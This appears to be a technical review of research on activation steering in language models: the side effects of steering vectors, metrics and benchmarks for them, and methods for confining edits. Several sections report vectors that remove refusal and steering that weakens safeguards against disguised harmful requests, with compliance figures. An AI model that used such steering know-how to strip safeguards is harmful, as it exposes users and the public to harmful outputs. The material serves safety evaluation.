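entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Suppose steering raises the target score from 0.6 to 0.8. This is half of the 0.4 increase that was possible, so effectiveness is 0.5. If four other scores change by 0, 0, −0.06 and −0.08, the average of the squared changes is 0.0025, and entanglement is the square root of that, 0.05, or 5 percentage points. One score rising by 0.10 while the other three stay the same would give the same entanglement, because squaring gives extra weight to large changes and ignores their sign.

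Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, which can be misleading. An effectiveness of 0.5 with an entanglement of 0.05 gives the same ratio, 10, as an effectiveness of 0.05 with an entanglement of 0.005. LAT had a ratio of 8.37 for reducing bias in Qwen, close to ACE's 9.68 for removing refusal. But ACE closed more than half the gap to its target, while every method closed less than a fifth of the gap for bias.

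### What moved and what didn't

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged across the three models and five methods. The figure in brackets is the share that came from harmful changes. Political opinions are left out because neither direction counts as harm.

| Measured behaviour | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
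| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Reasoning moved by less than 2 points whichever behaviour was steered, which is a problem for the usual checks for side effects. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends small versions of popular benchmarks and a measure of how well the model predicts good text. Those checks are worth running, but a vector can pass a reasoning benchmark while changing how the model flatters users or judges moral dilemmas.

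The reasoning result is also weaker than it looks, because the models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single token, without working through them. Goodfire's tool did far more damage to Llama models that reasoned before answering, though its steering strengths weren't limited the way Siu and colleagues limited theirs. On questions about long documents, unsteered Llama scored 26.1%, about the same as guessing among four options, so steering could hardly make it worse.

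Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, with falls of up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Most changes were far smaller. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, so an entanglement of 3.7 points corresponds to about four changed answers per test. Because the formula squares each change, random changes can't cancel out, and some of the smaller figures in the table may be noise. GPT-4o judged the social behaviours, and its agreement with human raters was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Siu and colleagues therefore treat these scores as showing trends. Errors by the judge can't explain a fall of 76%, but the difference between 3.7 and 4.2 isn't meaningful.

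Harmful changes were both more common and larger than beneficial ones. Of 990 measured changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero, but the harmful ones accounted for 84% of the entanglement. The main exception was epistemic integrity after removing refusal, where improvements made up most of the change. An engineer who tested only epistemic integrity might conclude that removing refusal had improved the model.

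Reducing hallucination had little effect on refusal in Siu and colleagues' tests, which used plainly worded harmful requests. However, *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors built from harmless data, including vectors for truthfulness, made models more vulnerable to requests written to get round their safeguards.

### The same goal, opposite side effects

When Siu and colleagues steered models to reduce intrinsic hallucination, the models' political answers also shifted. Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning opinions, with shifts of up to 28%, while Llama moved to the right by up to 25%. Applying a correction for Gemma's shift to Llama would have pushed Llama further right.

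It's unclear how much of this shift a user would notice. In the test, the model must choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement. In the main experiments, 67% of Llama's answers and 35% of Gemma's were not one of the permitted choices. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two options. These can change a lot even if the model would decline to choose.

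Other side effects were counterintuitive. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement raised its moral judgement score by up to 21 points, but with ACE and CAA it also increased both kinds of bias. Two vectors with the same goal can also have different side effects. PCA and CAA both reduced Llama's extrinsic hallucination, but PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA increased it. A safety test of one "hallucination vector" therefore doesn't cover another vector with the same name, or the same method on another model.

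The gain from steering can be small. Siu and colleagues report that PCA and CAA improved Llama's accuracy on extrinsic hallucination by about 50%, but even with the best settings found for each method, Llama got only about 11% of the validation questions right.

### Limiting the change on ordinary instructions

In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best on the target, but rejected any choice with a KL divergence above 0.1 on the first token of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. They repeated the experiments without this filter, and again with conditional steering, which applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble, or do not resemble, a reference direction.

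Removing the filter made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. For some methods, only the filter prevented strong steering. On Llama, the best PCA vector that passed the filter made the model comply with 6.6% of harmful validation requests, compared with 52.4% for the best vector without the filter.

The filter takes little compute, and in many cases it halves side effects without testing any of the behaviours it protects. But it can let a dangerous vector through. On Llama, DIM passed the filter and still led the model to comply with 79.5% of harmful requests. A vector can leave answers to everyday instructions almost unchanged while removing a safeguard that those instructions never trigger. On Gemma, every DIM vector against refusal failed the filter, so the same procedure can pass in one model and fail in another.

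Conditional steering offered the best compromise on refusal, where it was as effective as unfiltered steering with about as little entanglement as the standard setting. It also worked well on hallucination, with slightly more entanglement than filtered steering. It did worse on bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions that were meant to leave the vector off. Even with conditional steering, Llama complied with more harmful requests, showed much more explicit bias and did worse on moral dilemmas when Siu and colleagues steered it to reduce intrinsic hallucination.

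Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition may cause all these side effects. Confirming this would require isolating the overlapping components behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering vector moves them. Their benchmark measures only the model's answers, and they didn't steer with random directions, which would have been a simpler first test.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

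Ong and colleagues did include random directions, and they chose a much longer list of behaviours. The 67 behaviours include explanation habits such as using analogies, programming habits such as adding security checks, and several behaviours closely related to truthfulness, such as correcting misconceptions and limiting claims to the evidence. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

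For each behaviour they computed a difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed its behaviour in the right direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured the behaviours they couldn't steer.

They also limited each vector to strengths at which the text stayed coherent, judged by how predictable and repetitive it was. The maximum strength ranged from 0.8% to 6% of an activation's typical length in Gemma-3-4B, and from 30% to 80% in Qwen. The text stayed coherent with nearly all the vectors, so general breakdown can't explain most of the side effects.

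For each steered behaviour, each model answered 96 prompts, from "Book me a flight" to requests that might or might not be harmful, four times at each of five steering strengths. This produced about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of steered and measured behaviours, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line of score against strength. For example, if steering for thoroughness at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 changes the average score for giving examples to 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the slope is 0.1 points per unit of strength, and the side effect over the whole window of 4 units is 0.4 points. The slopes for all pairs form the cross-effect matrix, with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured one.

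Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, which is modest on a four-point scale but about twice the smallest change the experiment could detect. Some effects were much larger, as in these examples from Gemma-3-4B.

| Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Change in score |
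|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
| Working towards a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Adding security checks to code | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |

The headline percentage counts many harmless changes alongside worrying ones. Few people would call it a safety failure if a model steered to solve problems also gave more examples. The percentage also depends on the list of behaviours, since a list with many ways of being thorough will produce many connections.

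### One axis behind most of the movement

Most of these side effects followed a common pattern, with a single axis explaining about 64% of the variation in the matrix for all three models. At one end of this axis, the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and explains more background, while at the other it gives short, punchy answers. Many vectors with quite different names therefore have partly the same effect, making the model elaborate more or less.

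Ong and colleagues tested whether the judge was giving longer answers higher marks on everything. Differences in length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, and the axis remained dominant after they removed the usual relation between length and score. In unsteered answers, the strongest common pattern explained only 9–10% of the variation in scores. If the 67 scoring rules all described the same quality, a pattern like the one under steering should have appeared there too. Steering seems to move the model's answers along this axis much more than they ordinarily vary along it.

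The axis explains only part of the side effects. About half of the significant ones were mostly due to something else, and at least 80% kept their sign when Ong and colleagues removed the axis. In the Gemma models, the axis explained safety behaviours especially poorly, since they had little connection with elaboration. The connection was much stronger in Qwen, so steering Qwen to be more concise could change its refusals in a way we wouldn't expect from tests on Gemma.

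Relying on one judge is a more serious limitation. A second judge from another family, Qwen-3.6-27B, ranked a sample of answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but both judges used the same written definitions and could make the same mistakes. One of the researchers also rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the team's target of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The matrix is good evidence that steering changes many aspects of an answer, but weaker evidence that a column labelled "initiative" measures what people mean by initiative.

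### Random directions and the role of chance

In Ong and colleagues' test, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That is about a thirtieth of the median side effect of a real steering vector. This suggests that steering's side effects don't arise just because any direction overlaps a little with thousands of others, since random directions would then cause them too.

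This counts against chance overlap as the main cause. Small overlaps may exist but be too weak to change what the model writes. More likely, the vectors for different behaviours share something specific. Some behaviours may be related inside the model, and some of what the vectors share may come from the prompts used to build them. For example, an engineer who contrasts "explain the policy clearly" with its opposite will probably collect longer explanations on one side, and the vector will then include elaboration.

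The evidence is thin, however, because the test covered only six combinations and one random seed. It also doesn't rule out superposition. A model could store *related* concepts in overlapping directions because it has too few dimensions to separate them, and a random vector would reveal little of that overlap. The result does make the simplest form of Siu and colleagues' suggestion less plausible, namely that steering along any single direction disturbs many unrelated concepts.

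### Why cosine similarity is a poor safety check

In theory, how much a steering vector interferes with another property depends on its overlap with the direction the model uses to *read* that property, which may differ from the property's own steering vector. A common shortcut is to compute the cosine between the two steering vectors instead and assume that a small value means little interference. In safety work, this means checking that a new vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusal.

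In the matrix, 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other did so in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues retested the two effects in each of these pairs together and confirmed all 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

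Steering behaviour A can increase behaviour B even when steering B decreases A. The cosine between A and B can't predict this difference, because it is the same in both directions. For example, suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model reads A along (1, −1) and B along (1, 1). Adding A's vector then raises the reading of B by 1, while adding B's vector lowers the reading of A by 0.2.

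| Steering vector | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| B: (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | +1.4 |

The steering vectors for behaviours A and B each increase their own behaviour. Steering for A also increases B, but steering for B decreases A, even though the cosine similarity of 0.6 between the vectors suggests that each should increase both behaviours.

Across the whole matrix, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held back for testing, and the best of several corrected versions explained 23%. Correcting for the way activations normally vary helped on the Gemma models but not on Qwen, so an engineer would have to measure the side effects first to know which version to use.

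The check against the refusal direction did even worse. If it worked, vectors with a higher cosine to that direction would increase refusal more, but the correlation was slightly negative in all three models. With about 50 vectors per model, the true correlation could still be zero or weakly positive, but it is probably no higher than 0.06 to 0.19, depending on the model. That is too low for a safety check, and a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction can still weaken refusal.

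### Forecasting a side effect without steering

Ong and colleagues' alternative uses a steering vector for the steered behaviour, because the engineer will add that vector, and a probe for the measured behaviour, because a later layer has to read the result. It connects the two with a propagation map, a matrix that estimates how a change at one layer will appear several layers later.

They built the forecast for Gemma-3-4B as follows. They collected 1,288 unsteered answers, recorded the activations at layers 16 and 20, and had the judge score every behaviour. From these data they trained a probe, r, to predict each behaviour's score from the layer-20 activations. They also fitted a matrix, W, to predict the layer-20 activations from those at layer 16. For a steering vector v added at layer 16, the forecast is

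predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Suppose the steering vector is v = (1, 0) and the probe for another behaviour is r = (0, 1). Comparing them directly predicts no side effect, because they are perpendicular. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (1, −0.5), the forecast is −0.5, which means less of the measured behaviour. The method can also give different forecasts for behaviour A's effect on B and B's effect on A, because each forecast uses a different vector and a different probe.

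Ong and colleagues' method correctly predicted the direction of 68–78% of the side effects in the tenth it expected to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time. The method's ranking of a new vector's side effects also correlated better with the measured ranking (0.35–0.39) than the ordinary cosine's did (0.14–0.28), though repeating the measurement would give a correlation of 0.83–0.91.

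The propagation map's advantage over cosine similarity is less clear when predicting only the direction of an effect. Cosine similarity got the direction right for 66–75% of the effects it predicted to be largest, and the difference from the map wasn't statistically significant. A high cosine is therefore some evidence of which way another behaviour will move. A low cosine isn't reliable, though engineers take it as reassurance. The map also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, where cosine similarity can't be used because there is no second vector to compare.

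As a warning system, the forecast would miss most of the large side effects. The top tenth of its predictions contained only 18–23% of the side effects that really were among the largest, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of the ones it caught. Ranking each behaviour by how much it had moved under *other* vectors was a simpler and better way to find large effects, because some behaviours are easily disturbed. Of the five behaviours this method ranked highest, 42–54% were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. Someone who had already measured the matrix for a model could use it to choose which behaviours to test, and use the map to predict which way each would move.

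Better probes would probably help more than a better map. When Ong and colleagues replaced the map's estimate with the real change in activations after steering, the rankings improved only on Gemma-3-12B. Probes are trained on ordinary answers, so they may be inaccurate on activations that steering has pushed outside their usual range.

### When bias steering misses its target

Steering can appear to succeed even when its side effect is larger than its intended effect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (workshop paper, ICML machine-learning conference, 2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

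They warn that a single overall score can hide this. In an invented example, a model gives a stereotyped answer 40% of the time, an answer that contradicts the stereotype 40% of the time and an unrelated answer 20% of the time. Steering cuts unrelated answers to 5% and raises contradicting ones to 55%. Stereotyped answers fall from 50% to 42% of relevant answers, so a score based on that share would improve even though the model still gives a stereotyped answer 40% of the time.

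The finding matters because the public uses fine-tuned models, but a developer might reasonably test a vector on the simpler pretrained version first. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they spread out less evenly and point in more similar directions, which would make unrelated behaviours harder to move separately. The workshop was for small-scale experiments, so the result needs repeating on larger models and on properties other than bias. The result fits with Siu and colleagues' results on chat models, where steering against bias achieved little but unpredictably changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen.

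### Model size and the choice of tests

Siu and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion parameters and Ong and colleagues' had 12 billion, both far smaller than the models most people use. The evidence on size is too mixed to assume that a larger model will be safer, or more dangerous, to edit. In Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters alike, removing refusal affected social behaviours the most. In the cross-effect matrix, the share of pairs with a side effect rose from 33% in Gemma-3-4B to 49% in Gemma-3-12B, although the two models were steered at different strengths. But Goodfire's tool did less damage to a 70-billion-parameter Llama than to a smaller one.

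The side effects that researchers find can depend as much on the tests they choose as on the model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) describes steering chat models to resist misleading cues in a prompt, such as a hint towards a wrong answer. To check for side effects, the researchers removed the cue and asked the same questions. Accuracy stayed at 94–98%, which they regard as high, compared with 99% for a random direction. But steering corrected only 7–20% of the errors that the cues had caused. If cues caused errors on a fifth of questions, steering would raise accuracy by 1.4 to 4 points on prompts with a cue and lower it by 1 to 5 points on prompts without one. Using the same kind of question to check for side effects also can't show whether the model has become less polite or more willing to help with something harmful.

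Yang and colleagues measured most side effects for 500 steered concepts, using 20 MMLU questions per concept. At 75% accuracy, the sampling error is about 10 points for one concept but only 0.4 points for the average of all 500. The results are therefore precise enough to compare steering methods, but not to identify which concepts have vectors that do serious damage. An operator who plans to deploy one vector needs to test it on many more questions.

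It is also unclear how much of the movement comes from editing activations. Siu and colleagues and Ong and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with prompts asking for the same behaviours. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested how well prompts control qualities such as formality and reading difficulty. It found severe side effects in every model, including GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and more careful prompts helped only slightly. A model that becomes wordier when steered to explain policies might also become wordier when prompted to explain them. To isolate the effect of the edit, researchers would have to fill in the same matrix using prompts, adjusted to change each target behaviour as much as steering does, and subtract those results from the steering results.

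## Whether the edit stays safe when inputs change

The side-effect tests described so far mostly used ordinary prompts, and a steered model can pass them and still fail on others. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its internal harmfulness score is above 5. A plainly harmful request scores 10, a harmful request disguised to get past the safeguards scores 6, and a harmless question about making a prop knife scores 5.5. The unsteered model refuses all three. An engineer who wants fewer needless refusals adds a vector that lowers every score by 2. The model now answers the prop-knife question and still refuses the plainly harmful request, which scores 8, so the edit looks like a success. But the disguised request now scores 4, and the model answers it.

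The vector lowers the safety margin by the same amount on every prompt, so a test reveals the damage only if it includes prompts whose margin was already small.

### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds, and only the last covers this failure. General specificity is how well steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity is how well it preserves behaviours closely related to the target, such as refusing harmful requests when the target is to reduce needless refusals. Robust specificity is how well it preserves those related behaviours when the inputs change. They score each kind by subtracting the unsteered model's result from the steered model's.

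Robust specificity means that, even when inputs change, steering doesn't affect behaviour it was supposed to leave alone. This differs from transfer, which a researcher tests by checking whether a truth vector's intended effect carries over to new topics. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight, including AxBench, had checks of fluency or general performance. Two had checks of a related behaviour, but none had checks of related behaviour under changed inputs.

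Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Four of the methods add a vector, which is either derived from a difference in means, probe weights or ReFT-r1, or trained directly to make good answers more likely. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, ablates a direction. They steered at a single layer and token position, which they expected to disturb other behaviour least.

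### Following the supplied text

One of their two goals was faithfulness. For example, Arkansas won the US college basketball championship in 1994, but an altered passage names Duke as the winner. When asked who won that year, a faithful model should answer "Duke" if it has the altered passage, and "Arkansas" if it has no passage or one that only says Kentucky won in 1996. Since the passage about Duke is false, successful steering here makes the model more faithful but less truthful.

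The table shows how often the models gave the expected answer before and after steering with a difference in means.

| Model | Relevant passage (%) | No passage (%) | Irrelevant passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

All five methods followed this pattern on all four models. Steering raised scores by 8 to 27 points with a relevant passage, changed them by between −7 and +5 points without a passage, and lowered them by 10 to 25 points with an irrelevant one. Irrelevant passages misled the unsteered models too, but less. Before steering, Llama 8B scored 3 points lower with an irrelevant passage than with none; after steering, it scored 23 points lower. For Qwen, the drop grew from 17 points to 36.

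The no-passage test is easy because the model has no text to follow. The training data also lacked irrelevant passages, pairing each question with either a relevant passage or none. A vector for "repeat whatever the passage claims" would fit those examples just as well as a vector for "use the passage if it answers the question".

General specificity was mostly good, with two clear exceptions. The directly trained vector cut Llama 8B's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 55% to 28%, which is close to the score from guessing. ReFT-r1 left Qwen's MMLU score intact but made its text much less fluent, so a knowledge test alone would not have shown the damage.

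### Fewer needless refusals

The other goal was to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound alarming. To test control specificity, Goyal and Daumé gave the models plainly harmful requests. To test robust specificity, they disguised 100 harmful requests in 25 ways each, making 2,500 prompts. A model trained to detect harmful content scored the answers, and a safety score of 100 means it found no harm. The table again shows results for a difference in means.

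| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | Safety, plainly harmful requests | Safety, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety on disguised requests fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. The 30-point loss occurred with probe weights on Llama 8B. Goyal and Daumé describe it in their text as a 55% loss because they report losses as a share of the starting score.

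They conclude that steering largely preserved refusal of plainly harmful requests. That is fair for most combinations, but the exceptions matter if steering is used as a safeguard. Steering with probe weights raised Llama 8B's harm score on these requests from 3 to 13. In Llama 3B, three of the methods raised the score from 5 to 12 or 13.

### Constrained and unconstrained steering

An engineer can try to protect a related behaviour while building the vector. Goyal and Daumé built an unconstrained vector using only examples of the target behaviour. For the constrained version, they added refusals of harmful requests to the positive examples so that the vector would not push the model towards answering such requests.

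The constraint did little to preserve safety on disguised requests. Across the four methods that add a vector, the average loss of safety was 15.9 points with the constraint and 18.7 without it. Almost all of that difference comes from the directly trained vector. For the other three methods, the average loss was 17.2 points with the constraint and 17.4 without it. The constrained version of the trained vector was also a poor edit. It increased answers to harmless requests by only 4 points on Llama 8B and Qwen, and it nearly halved Qwen's MMLU score. On plainly harmful requests, the average loss of safety was about 2 points with or without the constraint.

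One reason may be that Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength and position that most increased answers to harmless requests relative to answers to plainly harmful ones. That choice already favours edits that pass the control test, so adding refusals to the training examples may have had little left to improve.

Partial orthogonalisation takes a direction for needless refusals, subtracts some of its overlap with a direction for justified refusals, and ablates what remains. This constraint resembles the correction that theory recommends when an engineer knows which direction to protect. With this method, safety on plainly harmful requests changed by −3 to +5 points, but safety on disguised requests still fell by 9 to 25 points.

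Goyal and Daumé suggest that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model answer harmless requests affects both. If so, a direction for justified refusal computed from plainly harmful requests offers little protection against disguised ones. Their evidence, a two-dimensional plot of activations that have thousands of dimensions, makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

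The problem extends beyond steering against refusal, since *Steering Externalities* found that truthfulness vectors can weaken a model's safeguards too.

### One fixed strength and three gates

Changed inputs can also weaken the intended effect. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this without retuning the vector for each new kind of prompt, since operators couldn't do so in practice. For each method and model, they chose one steering strength on separate data and used it for every test.

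Each multiple-choice question has one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that shows the opposite. The main measure is the average probability of the target answer, so 50% is chance level. An edit has to pass three tests.

| Gate | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Control | Target probability of at least 70%, and at least 15 points above the unsteered model; consistent results across questions |
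| Usefulness | Average accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by no more than 2 points |
| Robustness | The target probability keeps at least 80% of its normal value in the worst stress test |

Ding and colleagues give full verdicts for two methods that steer towards refusal. The first uses a difference in means. They call the second ITI, but it adds a probe's weights at one layer, whereas Li and colleagues' original ITI edits selected attention heads. They tested the methods on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B, some of which are now quite old.

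| Method | Control | Usefulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Failed on all four models | Passed on all four | Passed only on Gemma |
| Probe weights ("ITI") | Failed on all four | Failed on all four | Failed on all four |

On Gemma, probe weights raised accuracy on the refusal questions from 32% to 74% but still failed the strict control gate, partly because the average probability of the target answer was only 64%. The usefulness gate shows a clearer difference between the methods. On Llama 2 7B, the difference in means raised general accuracy by 1.5 points, while probe weights lowered it by 11. Two other methods, which use the directions in which activations vary most, cut the same model's reading-comprehension score by about 20 points on average.

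The robustness verdicts are less informative than they look, because an edit that falls to chance keeps a larger share of its normal value if that value was low. In every case the worst result came from a test that presented the question in an encoded form. The target probability then fell to between 46% and 51%, as if the models couldn't read the question and were guessing. The only edit to pass, the difference in means on Gemma, had the lowest normal value. It passed because it fell from 58% to 48%, keeping 83% of that value. Probe weights on the same model fell from 64% to 46%, keeping 72%, and failed. An edit that just met the control gate's 70% and then fell to 50% would also have failed.

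The encoded questions also show that a steady effect inside the model does not guarantee a steady effect on its answers. With probe weights on Llama 2 13B, the change in activations had a more consistent direction on encoded questions than on normal ones (0.91 versus 0.60, where 1 means the same direction every time), but the target probability fell from 75% to 49%. An operator who monitored only the activations would have missed this drop.

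### Small changes of wording

Three of Ding and colleagues' tests kept the question in plain English. One added a paragraph saying the question was part of an evaluation. Another added a rule about always siding with humans, placed both before and after the question. The third changed only the answer labels, from A and B to 1 and 2. The table shows the average probability of the target answer when a difference in means steered the models towards refusal.

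| Model | Normal (%) | Added context (%) | Added rule (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75 | 86 | 75 | 77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 61 | 55 | 61 |
| Gemma 7B | 58 | 62 | 48 | 56 |

The added rule did the most damage, but it changes more than the wording because it is a new instruction that may conflict with the steering. Added context raised the target probability on every model except Qwen. With these three tests alone, seven of the eight method-model combinations would have passed the robustness gate. The exception is probe weights on Llama 2 7B, where the added rule lowered the target probability from 77% to 59%.

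A small change in average probability can accompany a large change in the model's answers. With the new labels, Qwen's average probability for the target answer fell by only 5 points, but the share of questions on which that answer was the more probable one fell from 82% to 56%. Many of its answers must have been close to evenly balanced, so a small change in probability reversed them. The robustness gate uses only the average, so it doesn't measure the 26-point drop that someone using the model would notice.

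The largest losses the paper reports from changed wording are probably unreliable. They come from steering Llama 2 7B on hallucination, where every method's normal results are identical to those for corrigibility, a different behaviour. One method has a target probability of 36% on the normal hallucination questions but 60–68% on all three reworded versions. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the normal results from the wrong task.

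### Whether models fail without steering too

Unsteered models also make mistakes when inputs change, so a steered model's failure there doesn't by itself count against steering. A fair test compares the steered model with the alternative on the same inputs.

Goyal and Daumé provide that comparison with the unsteered model. Llama 8B was already unsafe on many disguised requests, with a score of 55, and steering with a difference in means cut the score to 27. Llama 3B started at 92, so its safeguards were working well before steering lowered the score to 77. Ding and colleagues report results for reworded and encoded questions only for steered models, so the falls in target probability could come from the steering, the model's difficulty with the question, or both.

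Neither paper compares steering with prompting or fine-tuning for the same goal. This matters most for needless refusals, because any method that makes a model more willing to answer might also make it easier to deceive. Goyal and Daumé's results are consistent with that. On Llama 8B, safety on disguised requests fell 19 points with the method that increased answers to harmless requests the least (4 points) and 30 points with the one that increased them the most (10 points). An instruction to refuse less often might have reduced safety just as much.

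Wu, Yu and colleagues' RePS vectors resisted attacks better than a prompt did. But that experiment tested whether the intended effect would last, and a vector that is hard for users to override could still weaken other safeguards.

To find out whether editing activations adds its own risk, researchers would need to adjust a prompt, a fine-tuned model and a steering vector until all three reduced needless refusals equally, then test them on the same disguised requests. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector would also be a useful control.

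## Methods for confining the edit to its target

Engineers can try to narrow an edit by steering fewer prompts, cleaning up the steering vector, or using the vector only during training. Each method might remove a side effect, reduce it, or move it to a behaviour that nobody measured. In the last case, the edit would look safer than it is.

### Steering only some prompts

If an engineer adds a refusal vector to every prompt, the model also refuses harmless requests. Conditional steering adds the vector only when the prompt seems to call for it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a second vector, the condition vector c, as a switch:

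h′ = h + f(s)αv

Here s is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c. The function f(s) is 1 when s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

"Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" built the condition vector c from 4,050 generated harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with an ordinary instruction. The vector is the direction along which the activations varied most. A search then found the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups, and whether to steer above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule was to steer when s, the similarity of the layer 7 activations to c, was below 0.048.

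Suppose activations had only two numbers, c was (1, 0), and a request to mock a classmate's religion produced the activation (1, 40). Its projection onto c is (1, 0), and the similarity is 1/√(1² + 40²) = 0.025. That is below 0.048, so the switch turns on and the refusal vector affects the rest of the answer. A harmless question with the activation (4, 40) has a similarity of 0.10, so the model answers it without steering. (Lee and colleagues also apply a non-linear adjustment to the projection, which this example leaves out.)

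The table shows refusal rates before and after conditional steering, on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

This is a large improvement on adding the same refusal vector everywhere. It brings these models to about the level of Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained for safety and which refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. But the harmful test prompts came from the same 45 categories as the training prompts, so these results don't show whether the switch would detect a disguised request. Other steered models have failed on such requests.

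The switch also works less well when the prompts to steer resemble the prompts to leave alone. Lee and colleagues tried to restrict a model to one subject by making it refuse all others. This worked better for hate speech, which is unlike the other categories, than for legal opinions. Siu and colleagues had the same difficulty with questions about bias. Herbster and colleagues' honesty methods apply a similar test to each token rather than to the whole prompt.

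In most categories of the one-subject experiment, conditional steering did better than a prompt that told the model which subject to accept. Lee and colleagues don't report results for such a prompt in the main test of harmful and harmless requests, and they didn't fine-tune the same models to refuse the same requests.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

A switch sometimes turns steering on when it shouldn't, and the response then has the full side effects. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried to reduce the harm from such mistakes. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B while steering it on ordinary prompts with many vectors, for concepts such as crime and anger. The training aimed to keep the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original, unsteered model. They called the method KL-then-steer, after the KL divergence that the training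 reduces.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on attacks after this training, although one would expect the training to make the model ignore steering altogether. They explain that attacks look unlike the ordinary prompts used in training. By the same reasoning, a harmless but unusual prompt may get little protection from steering.

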